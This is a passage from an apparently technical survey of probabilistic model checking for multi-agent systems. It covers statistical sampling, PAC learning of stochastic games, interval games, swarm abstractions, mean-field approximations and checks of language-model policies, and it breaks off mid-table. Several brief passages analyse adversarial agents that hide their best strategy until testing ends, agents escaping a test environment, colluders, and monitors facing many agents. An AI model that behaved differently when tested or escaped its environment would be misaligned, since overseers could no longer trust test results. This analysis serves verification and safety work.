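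Budde and colleagues surveyed existing tools and found that many use unsound methods by default. PRISM 4.8.1, for example, used an interval based on Student's t-distribution, which also relies on the observed variation. A second mistake is to check after every run whether the interval is narrow enough and stop as soon as it is. The interval tends to be narrowest when the results happen to be lopsided, so this rule is more likely to stop on misleading samples. AI evaluators make the same mistake when they stop as soon as their results look precise. Of ten tools that could choose the number of runs themselves, only two used a sound method by default.

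Expected costs are harder to estimate than probabilities. Suppose a run costs 1,000 with probability 0.001 and otherwise costs nothing. The expected cost is 1, but a sample of 500 runs has a 61% chance of containing no costs at all. In an experiment with a model of this kind, a nominal 95% interval contained the true value only about 39% of the time. No statistical method can give a reliable upper limit on the expected cost unless the user knows the maximum cost per run or some other fact about the system. A reliable lower limit is still possible, because costs that the sample missed can only raise the true value.

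### Why games are harder to sample

Simulating a game requires a rule for making the players' choices. The simplest rule is to toss a fair coin each time, but this doesn't estimate what a player can guarantee. In the game of agents A and B from the first section, the task gets done with probability 0.779 if both agents choose by fair coin tosses. A can guarantee 0.947, and the owner can count on 0.6 if nobody knows how A tends to choose. More simulations would make the estimate of 0.779 more precise, but wouldn't bring it closer to either of the other figures.

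A tester could instead run separate simulations for every pair of strategies. The game of A and B has only four pairs of the simplest kind of strategy, but one household in the four-household microgrid had 2 to the power of 19,536 strategies. Trying a random selection of strategies takes fewer simulations, but *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) points out that this gets close to the best strategy only if good strategies are common. It also gives a bound on one side only. If the most successful attack in the selection works 20% of the time, the attacker can achieve at least about 20%, but an attack outside the selection may do much better. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make an AI system misbehave, has the same limitation.

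A program can avoid this problem by estimating the game's transition probabilities instead of the results of its strategies. A game has far fewer transitions than strategies. Once the program has a range for each transition probability, it can calculate bounds that hold for every strategy at once.

### How the algorithm learns a game

*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) presents the first algorithm of this kind for stochastic games. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The algorithm returns an interval that misses the true value with probability at most δ. It applies to turn-based games in which one player tries to reach a goal and the other tries to prevent it.

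The program must be given where play starts, whose turn it is in each state and which actions are available. It must also be able to take an action and observe the next state. It also needs a number p_min no larger than the smallest nonzero transition probability in the game.

The program needs p_min to rule out transitions that it has not yet seen. If a transition is possible, the chance that n tries of its action all miss it is at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. For an allowed error of 0.001, 688 tries are enough if p_min is 0.01, but the program needs almost 7 million if p_min is one in a million. A user can read p_min off the code of a PRISM model, but usually has to assume it for a real system.

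The program starts by simulating runs in which both players choose at random. For every state and action, it counts how often each next state followed. It then turns the counts into cautious estimates by subtracting a margin from each observed fraction. For n tries of an action and an allowed error of d per transition, the margin is

c = √( ln(1/d) / (2n) )

Ashok and colleagues give the example of an action that leads to the goal or to a dead end, each with probability 0.5. In five tries, it reaches the goal once and the dead end four times. With d = 0.1, the margin is 0.48. The estimate for the goal is therefore 0, since 0.2 − 0.48 is negative, and the estimate for the dead end is 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32. This leaves a probability of 0.68 unassigned. The program computes a lower bound on the action's value by treating this remainder as never leading to the goal, and an upper bound by treating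 it as always leading there. The resulting interval, from 0 to 0.68, is wide, but it contains the true value of 0.5 even though the sample was misleading. After 500 tries, the margin is below 0.05.

All the estimates have to be right together, so the program divides the total failure chance δ among them. If the number of next states for an action is unknown, the program uses the largest number that p_min allows, which is 1/p_min. A game with six actions and p_min = 0.5 could have up to 12 transitions, so with δ = 0.1, each estimate is allowed a failure chance of about 0.008.

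Next, the program runs value iteration with these lower and upper values. If the gap between the starting state's two values is too wide, the program simulates more runs. From then on, each player chooses the actions that look best for it under the latest bounds, so the simulations concentrate on the parts of the game that matter. The first round of estimates uses half of δ, the second a quarter and so on, which keeps the total within δ. The user can stop the program at any time and still get a valid interval.

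A simulated run that enters a loop may never end, and the upper values inside the loop may stay too high, as they did for the player in the microgrid section who could wait forever. When a run seems stuck in a group of states, the program tries the actions inside the group often enough to be nearly certain that it hasn't missed an exit, and then ends the run. It also corrects the group's upper values as in a game with exact probabilities, setting them to 0 if the maximising player has no way out. The minimising player may have exits too, so the program applies this correction only where that player seems to do best by staying.

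The check for missed exits is essential. In one example, two states look like a closed loop because an action that can lead out of them has so far always led back. Without the check, the program would set the upper values of both states to 0, even though play can leave them and reach the goal.

The table applies these rules to the game of A and B. It assumes that the program has tried every action equally often, that the observed fractions equal the true probabilities, and that each transition has an error allowance of 0.001. The true value is 0.947.

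| Tries per action | Bounds if the number of next states is unknown | Bounds if it is known |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.857 to 0.981 | 0.905 to 0.981 |
| 10,000 | 0.917 to 0.959 | 0.935 to 0.959 |
| 100,000 | 0.938 to 0.951 | 0.943 to 0.951 |

In the last column, the program is given the number of next states for each action and has observed all of them. It can then assign the unassigned probability to the worst or best of these states instead of assuming certain failure or certain success.

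### An opponent that hides its best moves

The algorithm also assumes that the program can choose the opponent's actions during sampling, or that the opponent "plays fairly". Otherwise, an opponent could protect its best strategy by not using it until sampling is over.

*PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) shows that learning is impossible against an opponent that is free to keep the learner from exploring the game. In the paper's example, the minimising player moves first, and one of its actions leads straight to the goal. It would never choose this action in a real game, but if it always does so during learning, every run ends after one step and the other player learns nothing about the rest of the game.

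In the game of A and B, B could wait in every test and start blocking afterwards. If the program's list of B's actions includes blocking, the program assigns this untried action a lower value of 0. Given enough data on "ask", it can still establish a weaker guarantee, that A succeeds with probability 0.9. If the list omits blocking, the program computes a success probability close to 1 for A. A guarantee can therefore be false when the list omits an action.

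### What the algorithm achieved

Ashok and colleagues built their algorithm into PRISM-games and tested it on 16 combinations of a model and a property, of which 11 used MDPs and five used games. Each test ran for up to 30 minutes on one processor core with 1 GB of memory. The table gives the width of the final interval for the games. A width of 0 means the program found the value almost exactly, and a width of 1 means the test gave no information about the value.

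| Game | States | Width if the number of next states is known | Width if it is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective decision | 1,240 | 0 | 0.859 |
| Cloud service | 8,842 | 0.0003 | 0.049 |
| Team formation | 12,476 | 0 | 1 |
| Microgrid, first property | 62,245 | 0.096 | 1 |
| Microgrid, second property | 62,245 | 0.0006 | 1 |

When the program was given the number of next states, the width fell below 0.01 in 15 of the 16 tests. Without it, the width fell below 0.1 in only six tests, and in five the program learned nothing. In four of those five, it did not finish its first batch of 10,000 simulated runs.

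These were still large improvements. For an MDP with only 272 states, an earlier algorithm with a similar guarantee would have needed about 10³³⁸ steps before it could update a single value. The program also produced some results without visiting every state. For the cloud service, it visited 49% of the states when it was given the number of next states and 20% when it wasn't.

However, the samples came from existing models, where trying an action takes a tiny fraction of a second. The tests show that the program can recover probabilities somebody had written down, but not how well it would work on a physical system or an AI agent, where each try is slow and the tester may be unable to return to a given state.

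### Fewer samples and a fixed limit

Meggendorfer and colleagues reduced the number of samples mainly by estimating only what affects the answer. If an action has two possible next states, one estimate is enough, because the other probability follows from it. If two transitions always occur one after the other, the program can estimate the chance of passing through both. And if a player can move between the states of a loop indefinitely, the exact probabilities inside the loop don't matter, because that player can eventually reach every state in it.

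The paper reports tests of these changes on nine MDP problems. Each test measured the precision that the older method reached with a given set of samples, and then how many samples the new method needed to match it. In two cases, the new method needed about half as many. In a model of how devices choose network addresses, it needed 455 samples instead of 61,140. The paper does not report the same experiment for games, where the shortcut for loops would be harder to use because the opponent also influences whether play stays in the loop.

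Better confidence intervals saved less, typically about a fifth of the samples. Meggendorfer and colleagues used a corrected version of the Wilson interval and treated it as sound. A later survey by Budde and colleagues, co-written by the same three researchers, reports that this interval contains the true value slightly too rarely when the required confidence is high. Learning a whole model requires high confidence for each transition, because each gets only a small share of the allowed error. The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids this problem and needs about as many samples.

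Neither improvement lets a user predict how many samples a game will need. No general formula can predict this from the number of states and actions alone, because a play may take arbitrarily long to reach the goal. Asadi and colleagues give the example of a player who wants to minimise the probability of reaching the goal and has two actions. The fast action reaches the goal at once with probability 0.8 and otherwise makes it unreachable, while the slow action reaches it with probability 0.001 and otherwise lets the player choose again. In a test that stops after 100 steps, the slow action looks much better because repeating it reaches the goal only about 10% of the time. Without a time limit, repeating it reaches the goal with probability 1, so the player should choose the fast action.

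They therefore require the user to supply a limit L such that, whatever the minimising player does, the other player has a best reply whose successful runs last at most L steps on average. In the example, L must be at least 1,001. Given L, they prove the first bound on the number of samples for such games that grows only polynomially with the size of the game, L and the required accuracy. Their method also works if each player learns separately and sees only its own states and actions.

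A polynomial number of samples can still be far too many in practice. The limit on samples is proportional to the cube of the number of states, the seventh power of L and the tenth power of 1/ε. For 100 states, two actions, L = 10, ε = 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, the formula gives about 4 × 10²⁴ samples, ignoring an unknown constant factor. This is a worst-case limit, and a particular game may need far fewer.

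### Games in which nature picks the probabilities

A user may already have a range for each probability, perhaps from a measurement, an expert or agents' logs. An interval game uses these ranges instead of exact numbers. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* extends PRISM-games to interval games by adding an imaginary player, called nature, who picks the probabilities within the ranges. In a zero-sum property, nature works against the coalition, so the computed value holds for every combination of probabilities that the ranges allow.

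In the game of A and B, "ask" succeeds with probability 0.9 and "block" makes the task fail with probability 0.5. Suppose each number could be off by 0.05 in either direction. In the worst case for A, "ask" succeeds with probability 0.85, so play moves to B with probability 0.15, and "block" makes the task fail with probability 0.55, so play returns to A with probability 0.45. The value v of the starting state then satisfies v = 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.45 × v, which gives v = 0.85/0.9325, or about 0.912, compared with 0.947 under the original estimates. In the best case for A, the value is about 0.977. A's guaranteed chance of success therefore lies between 0.912 and 0.977 for any probabilities within these ranges.

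Okamoto's inequality shows how much data such ranges require. To estimate both probabilities to within 0.05, with at most a 0.05 chance that either estimate is off by more than that, a tester needs 877 tries of "ask" and 877 of "block". Reducing the error to 0.01 requires 21,911 tries of each. If the observed fractions are then 0.9 and 0.5, A's guaranteed value is at least 0.940.

With more than two possible next states, nature first gives each state the minimum of its range. It then distributes the remaining probability, starting with the state that is worst for the coalition and raising each state to at most its maximum. Suppose three next states are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, with ranges of 0.5 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.05 to 0.15. The minimums add up to 0.75, which leaves 0.25. The worst state gets 0.10 of this and the middle one gets 0.15, so the expected value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.675.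 The program does this for every joint action, fills in the table for the state and solves it with the same kind of linear program as before.

The value of a zero-sum game is the same whether nature picks the probabilities before or after the players act. The program can therefore solve nature's problem once for each joint action rather than once for every strategy.

Nature may pick the worst probability for each state and action separately, which can make the result too pessimistic. Suppose a bad connection makes A's requests and B's blocking fail more often by the same amount. When "ask" succeeds with probability 0.85, "block" causes failure with probability 0.45 and A's value is about 0.926. The program would still return 0.912, because it allows the connection to be bad for A and good for B at the same time.

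In the robot grid, the 0.25 chance of an obstacle determines the probabilities in all the states, so a tester can estimate it once without visiting them all. But if the user enters the estimate as a range, nature may pick a different value from that range for each state and joint action.

### Equilibria that survive uncertainty

A robust equilibrium is a set of strategies that remains a Nash equilibrium for every allowed choice of probabilities. Some games have no robust equilibrium, even though they have a Nash equilibrium for each fixed choice.

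For example, suppose a player can use one of two doors, and each opens with a probability somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. No strategy is best for all the allowed probabilities. Whichever door she chooses, the other may be more likely to open, and if she tosses a coin to decide, one door may still be better than the coin toss. The zero-sum question still has a clear answer, since she can guarantee a probability of at least 0.4 with either door.

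To find a robust equilibrium, the program lets nature minimise the sum of the two players' results. It lists the equilibria of the resulting table, then rechecks each one by looking for the probabilities and the change of strategy that would benefit a player most. It discards an equilibrium if either player could gain more than a small tolerance. If none is left, it stops without an answer.

### What the uncertainty costs

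Angel He and David Parker, who developed the extension, ran it on the concurrent benchmarks described earlier. In most of them, they replaced each probability with an interval extending 0.01 above and below it. Checking a zero-sum property took at most about twice as long as with exact probabilities. The largest models had over 2 million states and 10 million transitions. In one case, the interval version was faster because the values settled after fewer rounds.

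Equilibria took more computation, which is why the limit mentioned earlier was lower for them, at about 0.4 million states. The table shows the results for two robots that must cross a grid in no more steps than the length of its side. The last two columns give the sum of the two robots' probabilities of arriving in time.

| Side of grid | Time, exact | Time, intervals | Sum, exact | Sum, intervals |
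|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.26 s | 0.60 s | 1.55 | 1.50 |
| 8 | 1.03 s | 54.74 s | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 8.55 s | 2,895.60 s | 0.49 | 0.40 |

On the largest grid, the calculation took more than 300 times as long. The loss in value also grows with the length of the journey. An uncertainty of 0.01 in each step lowers the sum by about 3% on the smallest grid and 18% on the largest, because the worst-case probabilities can reduce it a little at every step.

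Some of the published zero-sum values change in an unexpected direction when the probabilities become uncertain. On the grid of side 12, the lowest expected number of steps that robot 1 can guarantee falls from 13.15 to 12.84. The exact probabilities lie within the uncertain ranges, so the worst case for robot 1 should be at least 13.15. The lower figure would make sense if the probabilities were chosen from those ranges to help robot 1 arrive sooner. Anyone who wants a guarantee about a quantity to be minimised should therefore check whether the analysis assumes the most or the least favourable probabilities.

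### Two sides and known transitions

The extension handles games between two players. Either player can be a coalition, as in the benchmark where one sender faces two others, but the extension cannot handle three agents with separate goals. For equilibria, nature already acts as a third player, and the program relies on a shortcut that reduces the calculation to a table for two players.

The user also has to know which transitions are possible. Each one must either be excluded or have a minimum probability above zero, because a range that includes zero can change the answer completely. Suppose an agent can repeat an attempt without limit, and each attempt succeeds with a probability between 0 and 0.01. The agent is certain to succeed eventually if the true probability is 0.0001, but it never succeeds if the true probability is 0. More precise measurements would not determine which is the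 case as long as the range still included zero.

Estimates from samples often produce such ranges. With Okamoto's inequality and a 0.001 probability of error on each side, a transition that occurs in 1% of tries needs about 34,500 tries before its range excludes zero. The Clopper-Pearson interval is more useful because its lower limit is above zero as soon as the transition has occurred once. To rule out a transition that has never occurred, the user must either find a rule that makes it impossible or assume a minimum probability for every possible transition. If that minimum is one in a million, ruling out a single unseen transition at 95% confidence takes about 3 million tries of the same action in the same state.

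## Swarms of identical agents

A model of a large population of agents can be too big for a computer's memory. The usual remedy is abstraction, which replaces the model with a smaller one that gives either the same results or bounds on them. Abstraction works best when the agents are identical, because a question about the whole population rarely depends on which agent does what.

### Counting agents instead of tracking them

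Suppose 20 identical agents each have five local states, such as idle, reading, writing, waiting and finished. A model that tracks every agent separately has one joint state for each combination of the agents' local states, for a total of 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion.

If the agents are interchangeable, the model only needs to record how many are in each local state. With 20 agents and five local states, each possible set of counts corresponds to a row of 20 dots split into five groups by four dividers. The row has 24 positions, so there are (24 × 23 × 22 × 21)/(4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 10,626 ways to place the dividers.

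Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker's *Symmetry Reduction for Probabilistic Model Checking* shows that the smaller model gives exactly the same answers for Markov chains and MDPs if swapping any two agents leaves the model's behaviour unchanged and the property does not single out an agent. The program adds up the probabilities of all transitions that lead to the same counts. For example, if each of three idle agents starts reading with probability 0.1, exactly one of them does so with probability 3 × 0.1 × 0.9², or 0.243. A property about one agent can still be checked if the model tracks that agent separately and counts the other 19, which takes 5 × 8,855 = 44,275 states.

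Kwiatkowska and colleagues measured the savings on a computer with 1 GB of memory.

| Protocol | Processes | States before | States after | Checking time before | Checking time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement by shared coin tosses | 10 | 2.8 billion | 136,708 | 7.7 hours | 7 minutes |
| Agreement by shared coin tosses | 16 | 210 trillion | 1.5 million | Over 24 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Agreement despite faulty members | 20 | 9.5 × 10¹⁹ | 91 million | Out of memory | 12 minutes |

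Counting can shrink a model of N agents by at most a factor of N!, the number of ways to rearrange them. The number of count vectors also grows with the population. With 1,200 agents, about as many as in an incident described later, and five local states per agent, there are about 87 billion count vectors. Storing one eight-byte number for each would take about 700 GB.

### Recording only which states are occupied

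*Counter Attack on Byzantine Generals* (2012) calls counting exactly how many agents are in each local state "only a change in representation". Shrinking the model further requires discarding information. In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano record only which local states contain at least one agent. With five local states, there are 31 possible sets of occupied states, however many agents there are.

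| What the model records | 20 agents | 1,200 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent's local state | 95 trillion | A number with 839 digits |
| Number of agents in each local state | 10,626 | 87 billion |
| Which local states are occupied | 31 | 31 |

The user writes a template for each type of agent, listing its local states, actions and probabilities, and another for the environment. An agent can act alone or with the environment, and some actions involve everyone at once. An imaginary scheduler makes every choice that isn't random, including who acts next. If the property mentions particular agents, the model tracks those agents exactly and abstracts the rest.

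Because the model doesn't count the agents in each state, it can't determine whether a state is empty after an agent leaves. Suppose the idle and reading states are occupied, and an idle agent starts reading. The idle state is now empty if that was the last idle agent, and still occupied otherwise. The model lets the scheduler choose either outcome. It can therefore reproduce the behavior of a swarm of any size, but it also allows behavior that no real swarm could produce, such as an endless stream of agents leaving a state that held only one.

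The highest probability in the abstract model is therefore at least as high as in any larger swarm. If the probability of a collision never exceeds 5% in the abstract model, it never exceeds 5% in any swarm above a small minimum size, and the program checks the few smaller swarms directly. If the probability can exceed 5% in the abstract model, the cause may be behaviour that no real swarm can produce, so the program returns "fail" instead of an answer. Some of these failures are unavoidable, because no program can decide the question for every template.

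### Three example swarms

In one example by Lomuscio and Pirovano, robots move along a track and should stop between positions 19 and 21. Some have a sensor that can be off by up to two units in either direction. These robots stop when their sensor reads at least 20, and they signal the robots without sensors to stop. At position 18, a sensor reads 20 with probability 0.2, and one such reading can stop the robots without sensors too early. The chance of at least one such reading is 20% with one sensor-equipped robot and 79% with seven, and approaches 100% as more are added.

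The abstract model therefore gives a maximum probability of 1 that a robot without a sensor stops outside the target. This upper bound is correct but guarantees nothing. The exact model with seven sensor robots had 15.7 million states and took 16 minutes to build and check.

In another example, robots leave a nest, look for food and bring it back. The abstract model has 766,977 states and took just over four minutes to build. It shows that a swarm of any size delivers food in fewer than eight steps with probability at most 0.75, and in fewer than 16 steps with probability at most 0.99. These limits stay below 1 because only one robot acts in each step, so adding robots doesn't add actions. Both limits assume the scheduler most favorable to the swarm. Someone relying on the swarm for food would want to know the minimum probability under the least favorable scheduler.

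In the third example, some agents send messages over four channels and others jam the channels. A transmission succeeds with probability 0.8 on a free channel and 0.3 on a jammed one, and the receiver accepts one message per round. With six messages and 25 rounds, the worst-case probability of not delivering them all is 0.1935. The largest model, with 14 messages and 45 rounds, has just over a million states. The program took under five minutes to compute its worst-case probability, which is 0.5089.

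A simpler calculation gives the same figures. If there are enough jammers to block every channel in every round, a message gets through in each round with probability 0.3. The chance of fewer than six deliveries in 25 rounds is then 0.1935. The model checker also showed that this chance is no higher for any swarm, whatever its size and however it schedules its moves.

All three examples are models of protocols. Lomuscio and Pirovano don't compare their results with physical robots.

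### Swarms that work once they are large enough

Some tasks need a minimum number of agents. In *Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano check whether a property holds in every swarm above some size. All agents act at the same time and choose their actions at random with fixed probabilities. In a large enough swarm, almost every action possible at a given step is chosen by at least one agent. Their abstract model assumes that every possible action is chosen. If the property has a time limit, their program can always decide whether such a size exists.

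They tested this on simulated ants that have to visit every cell of a square grid whose opposite edges are joined. Each ant marks its cell, looks at the neighbouring cells and moves to one with the fewest marks. On a 5 × 5 grid, the program took about two seconds to establish that a large enough swarm covers the grid within 13 steps with probability at least 0.95. It took another 81 seconds to find that 145 ants are enough.

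This deadline is the earliest possible, because the farthest cell is four moves away, each move takes three steps, and marking the cell takes one more. The figure of 145 may be higher than necessary, because the calculation requires every possible path to be followed by at least one ant. On a 10 × 10 grid, the program established in about four seconds that some number of ants is enough, but it ran out of time before finding such a number.

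### Guarantees against any number of opponents

In these two methods, agents either follow a scheduler or act at random. In *Parameterised Verification of Strategic Properties in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano (2020) add strategies and ask what a coalition can guarantee regardless of how many other agents there are or what they do. Their program builds on the version of PRISM-games for concurrent games.

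Every agent in this model can choose to do nothing, and the others can't tell that it is there. Adding opponents therefore never raises the probability that the coalition can guarantee. The smallest swarm gives an upper bound on this probability. The abstract model gives a lower bound, because its opponent can do anything that any number of agents could do.

In the example, one agent's goal is to send at least three messages in 15 steps over four channels. A message gets through with probability 0.4 on a free channel and 0.1 on a jammed one. With three jammers, the sender does best by picking a channel at random. It finds the free one a quarter of the time, so a message gets through with probability 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.175. The values in the table for other numbers of jammers follow from the same reasoning.

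| Jammers | Chance per message | Guaranteed chance of sending three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.973 |
| 1 | 0.325 | 0.910 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.764 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.503 |
| 4 or more | 0.1 | 0.184 |

Lomuscio and Pirovano likewise found that the guaranteed probability stops falling once there are five agents. Their program computed both bounds in about five seconds, whereas checking the five-agent game alone took about 450 seconds.

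If the property has a time limit, large enough swarms provably come as close as desired to the abstract model's lower bound, so the program can always determine whether a guarantee holds for every swarm size. Without a time limit, the program may keep checking larger swarms without finding an answer.

The method also requires a lot of computation, even for models with few states, because the opponents' move in each step is a set of actions, and the number of such sets grows exponentially with the number of actions. In the jamming example, each additional channel multiplied the number of transitions by about five. With five channels and 25 messages, the model had only 104 states but almost 1.7 million transitions. With 50 messages, the program exceeded its ten-minute limit.

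### Treating the population as a set of fractions

Mean-field approximation replaces the random counts with fractions that change in a predictable way. Suppose agents can learn a useful tip from each other. In each step, an agent that doesn't know it learns it with probability 0.5 times the fraction of agents that do, and an agent that knows it forgets it with probability 0.1. If a fraction m knows the tip, the approximation for the next step is

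m + 0.5 × m × (1 − m) − 0.1 × m

The fraction starts at 0.1 and rises to 0.135 after one step and 0.1799 after two. This calculation takes the same effort for ten agents as for a million.

For N agents, the exact average after two steps is 0.1799 − 0.0259/N, so the approximation is too high by about 0.0026 for ten agents and 0.00002 for 1,200. *A refined mean field approximation of synchronous discrete-time population models* (Gast, Latella and Massink, 2018) proves that the error in such averages generally shrinks in proportion to 1/N over a fixed number of steps, if the transition probabilities change smoothly with the fractions. It also gives a formula for most of this error, and correcting for it makes the approximation more accurate for small populations.

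Individual runs differ more from the average. After the first step, the fraction typically deviates by about 7 percentage points with ten agents and 0.7 points with 1,200 agents. This deviation shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of agents.

Long-run predictions need a further condition. In the example, the approximation settles at 0.8, but in a finite population all the agents may forget the tip, and then nobody can learn it again. If only one of ten agents knows the tip, the tip is lost in the first step with probability 0.1 × 0.95⁹, or about 6%. Gast and colleagues therefore require the fractions to approach a single equilibrium from every starting point, and to do so exponentially fast once they are near it.

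Interactions must also be spread widely among the agents. *Mean-field Approximations for Stochastic Population Processes with Heterogeneous Interactions* (2021) notes that the mean-field approximation is well founded when every agent interacts with all the others, but that it was unclear whether this held when some pairs of agents don't interact. *Accuracy criterion for mean field approximations of Markov processes on hypergraphs* (2022) bounds the error of a version with separate equations for each agent. The bounds are strong if connections are spread evenly across the network.

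*Mean Field and Refined Mean Field Approximations for Heterogeneous Systems* (Allmeier and Gast, 2021) shows that the error of the mean field approximation is still proportional to 1/N when every agent is different, as long as no small group interacts much more often than the others. The approximation then needs one equation for each agent and local state, or 6,000 equations for 1,200 agents with five local states. In the paper's examples with about 30 or more agents, a refined version was more accurate than any simulation of reasonable length.

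However, an average can hide a rare event. Suppose each of 1,200 agents independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of its test environment. The mean-field result is that 0.1% of them get out, but the chance that at least one does is about 70%. The mean-field approximation also assumes that agents follow fixed rules, so it doesn't show what a coalition could achieve by choosing its strategy.

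### Merging states and narrowing the bounds

Game-based abstraction works even if a model contains no identical agents. It merges states that seem similar and adds a player who decides which of the merged states the model is in. Solving the game with this player as an opponent gives a lower bound, and solving it with the player as a helper gives an upper bound.

For example, an agent receives an easy task with probability 0.5, a medium one with probability 0.3 and a hard one with probability 0.2. It completes these tasks with probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, respectively. Its exact chance of success is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.79.

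If the program merges all three kinds of task, the added player can make every task hard or every task easy, so the bounds are 0.5 and 0.9. If this range is too wide, the program refines the abstraction by splitting a merged state. Separating the hard tasks gives a lower bound of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74 and an upper bound of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. A user who needs a success rate of at least 0.7 can stop here. Otherwise the program also separates the easy and medium tasks and gets 0.79.

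Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker introduced the method in *Game-based Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes* (2006) and tried it on Zeroconf, a protocol by which devices choose their own network addresses. The method keeps the original decision maker and the added player separate, so the program can compute both a lower and an upper bound on the best result the decision maker can achieve. In the swarm model with occupied states, by contrast, the same scheduler makes the agents' choices and fills in the missing counts, so the model gives only an upper bound on the highest probability and sometimes has to return "fail".

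Abstraction makes the model smaller by grouping states that behave alike. If nearly every state affects the result differently, the program has to keep splitting these groups until the abstract model is almost as large as the original.

### Checking components separately

Assume-guarantee reasoning divides a system into components instead of merging its states. In the scheme that Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe for PRISM-games, if one component guarantees an assumption A, and another achieves a goal B as long as A holds, then the two together achieve B.

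Suppose one agent fetches data and another writes a report. The user checks that the fetcher delivers the data within five steps with probability at least 0.98, whatever the writer does. A second check shows that the probability of the data arriving on time and the writer still failing is at most 0.05, whatever else the fetcher does. The report can fail only if the data is late or the writer fails despite having it on time, so the probability of failure is at most 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07, even if the two events are related. If each agent has 10,000 states, the combined model could have 100 million, but the program only has to check two much smaller models.

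The hard part is finding a suitable assumption. The fetcher may not be able to guarantee data within three steps as often as the writer needs it. PRISM-games can compute a Pareto curve, like the one for the drone's mission time and safety, to show how much one component must guarantee for another to reach its goal. It supports this method for games between a controller and its environment. It finds a strategy for the controller in each component, and the user combines these into a strategy for the whole system.

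Basset, Kwiatkowska and colleagues applied the method to an aircraft's main electric power network in *Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Games with Multiple Long-Run Objectives* (2015). Their program synthesised controllers for parts of the network separately, and together the controllers ensured a given level of reliability. Such a network suits the method because engineers design its components and know how they connect.

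Adding up failure probabilities can give a useless bound in large populations. If each of 1,200 agents breaks its guarantee with probability 0.001, the sum is 1.2, which is no use as a bound because no probability exceeds 1. To keep the sum below 0.05, each agent's probability would have to be below about 0.00004. Establishing this by testing, at 95% confidence, would take about 72,000 runs without a failure.

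### Whether AI agents are similar enough

AI agents often run on the same network but aren't necessarily interchangeable. A coding agent and a reviewing agent, for example, have different instructions, tools and permissions. If swapping them would change what happens, a model that only counts agents can produce wrong results.

Differences in instructions matter less when the agents are treated as opponents. In the strategic version by Lomuscio and Pirovano, all agents have the same possible actions, but each may choose among them differently. One template can therefore cover agents with different prompts if they have the same tools and permissions. The environment can also belong to the coalition, so a user could model a monitor as the environment and check what it can guarantee against any number of agents.

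Long memories make the state space grow quickly. An agent whose notes contain 20 independent yes-or-no facts has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 local states. Even 1,000 local states per agent are too many for counting, because 20 such agents have about 5 × 10⁴¹ count vectors. The next section describes ways to group a network's inputs, but the text in a language model's context can vary in far more ways than a robot's position.

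As with suspected colluders, a worst-case analysis can omit most of this memory. The local state then only needs to record facts that change the agent's options, such as whether it has a password. The resulting bound may be very pessimistic, as in the jamming example, where enough opponents block every channel.

The swarm models also limit how agents affect each other. In the strategic version, an agent's next state can depend on which actions the others took, but not on who took them or how many did. Agents that send each other free text can pass on a plan, a password or a false claim, and each message may have a different effect. Mean-field approximation works poorly when a coordinator instructs all the other agents, because it has a large effect on everyone. The modeller can handle a single coordinator by making it part of the environment.

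Grouping agents into a few types still works for some systems. Suppose a company runs 1,000 support agents with the same instructions and tools. Each handles one request at a time and starts the next with an empty context. Three local states may be enough to analyze waiting times: idle, working and waiting for approval. A smaller group of agents that approve refunds can form a second type.

Each additional type reduces the saving, as the table shows for 20 agents with five local states each.

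| Types | Agents per type | Count vectors | Combinations of occupied states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10,626 | 31 |
| 2 | 10 | 1,002,001 | 961 |
| 4 | 5 | 252,047,376 | 923,521 |

Agents of the same type may still differ a little. If one support agent asks for approval in 8% of cases and another in 12%, the modeller can give the type a probability range of 8% to 12%, as in an interval game. The owner can measure the range by giving the same requests to different agents.

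## Trained agents and language models in small simulated worlds

The swarm models describe each type of agent by a short template of states, actions and probabilities. Nobody can write such a template for a neural network by reading its weights. But if the agent's world is a small MDP, a program can give the network each state and record the action it chooses. The recorded choices turn the MDP into a Markov chain, which a model checker can analyse.

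The tool COOL-MC connects trained agents to the Storm model checker. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) extends it to language models, and *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies it to treatment decisions in a model of intensive care.

### One question for every state

One of the test worlds, Frozen Lake, is a 4 × 4 grid with squares numbered from 0 to 15 row by row. The player starts at square 0 in the top left corner and must reach square 15 in the bottom right. Squares 5, 7, 11 and 12 are holes. Because the ice is slippery, the player moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.33 and otherwise slips to one side or the other. If a move would take the player off the grid, the player stays in place.

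For each state, the program sends the language model a prompt containing the rules, the player's position and an instruction to reply with one word, such as DOWN. It then converts the reply into an action. If the reply at square 0 is DOWN, the player moves to square 4 with probability 0.33, slips to square 1 with probability 0.335, and stays put with probability 0.335. The program adds squares 1 and 4 to the chain and prompts the model for an action at each of them next, so it only covers squares that the model's replies can lead to. When it finds no new states, it passes the chain to Storm.

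Gross and colleagues tested five small language models and compared them with an agent trained by reinforcement learning, meaning its network learned by trial and error in the same world.

| Player | Probability of falling | States | Transitions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0.98 | 17 | 39 | 15,276 s |
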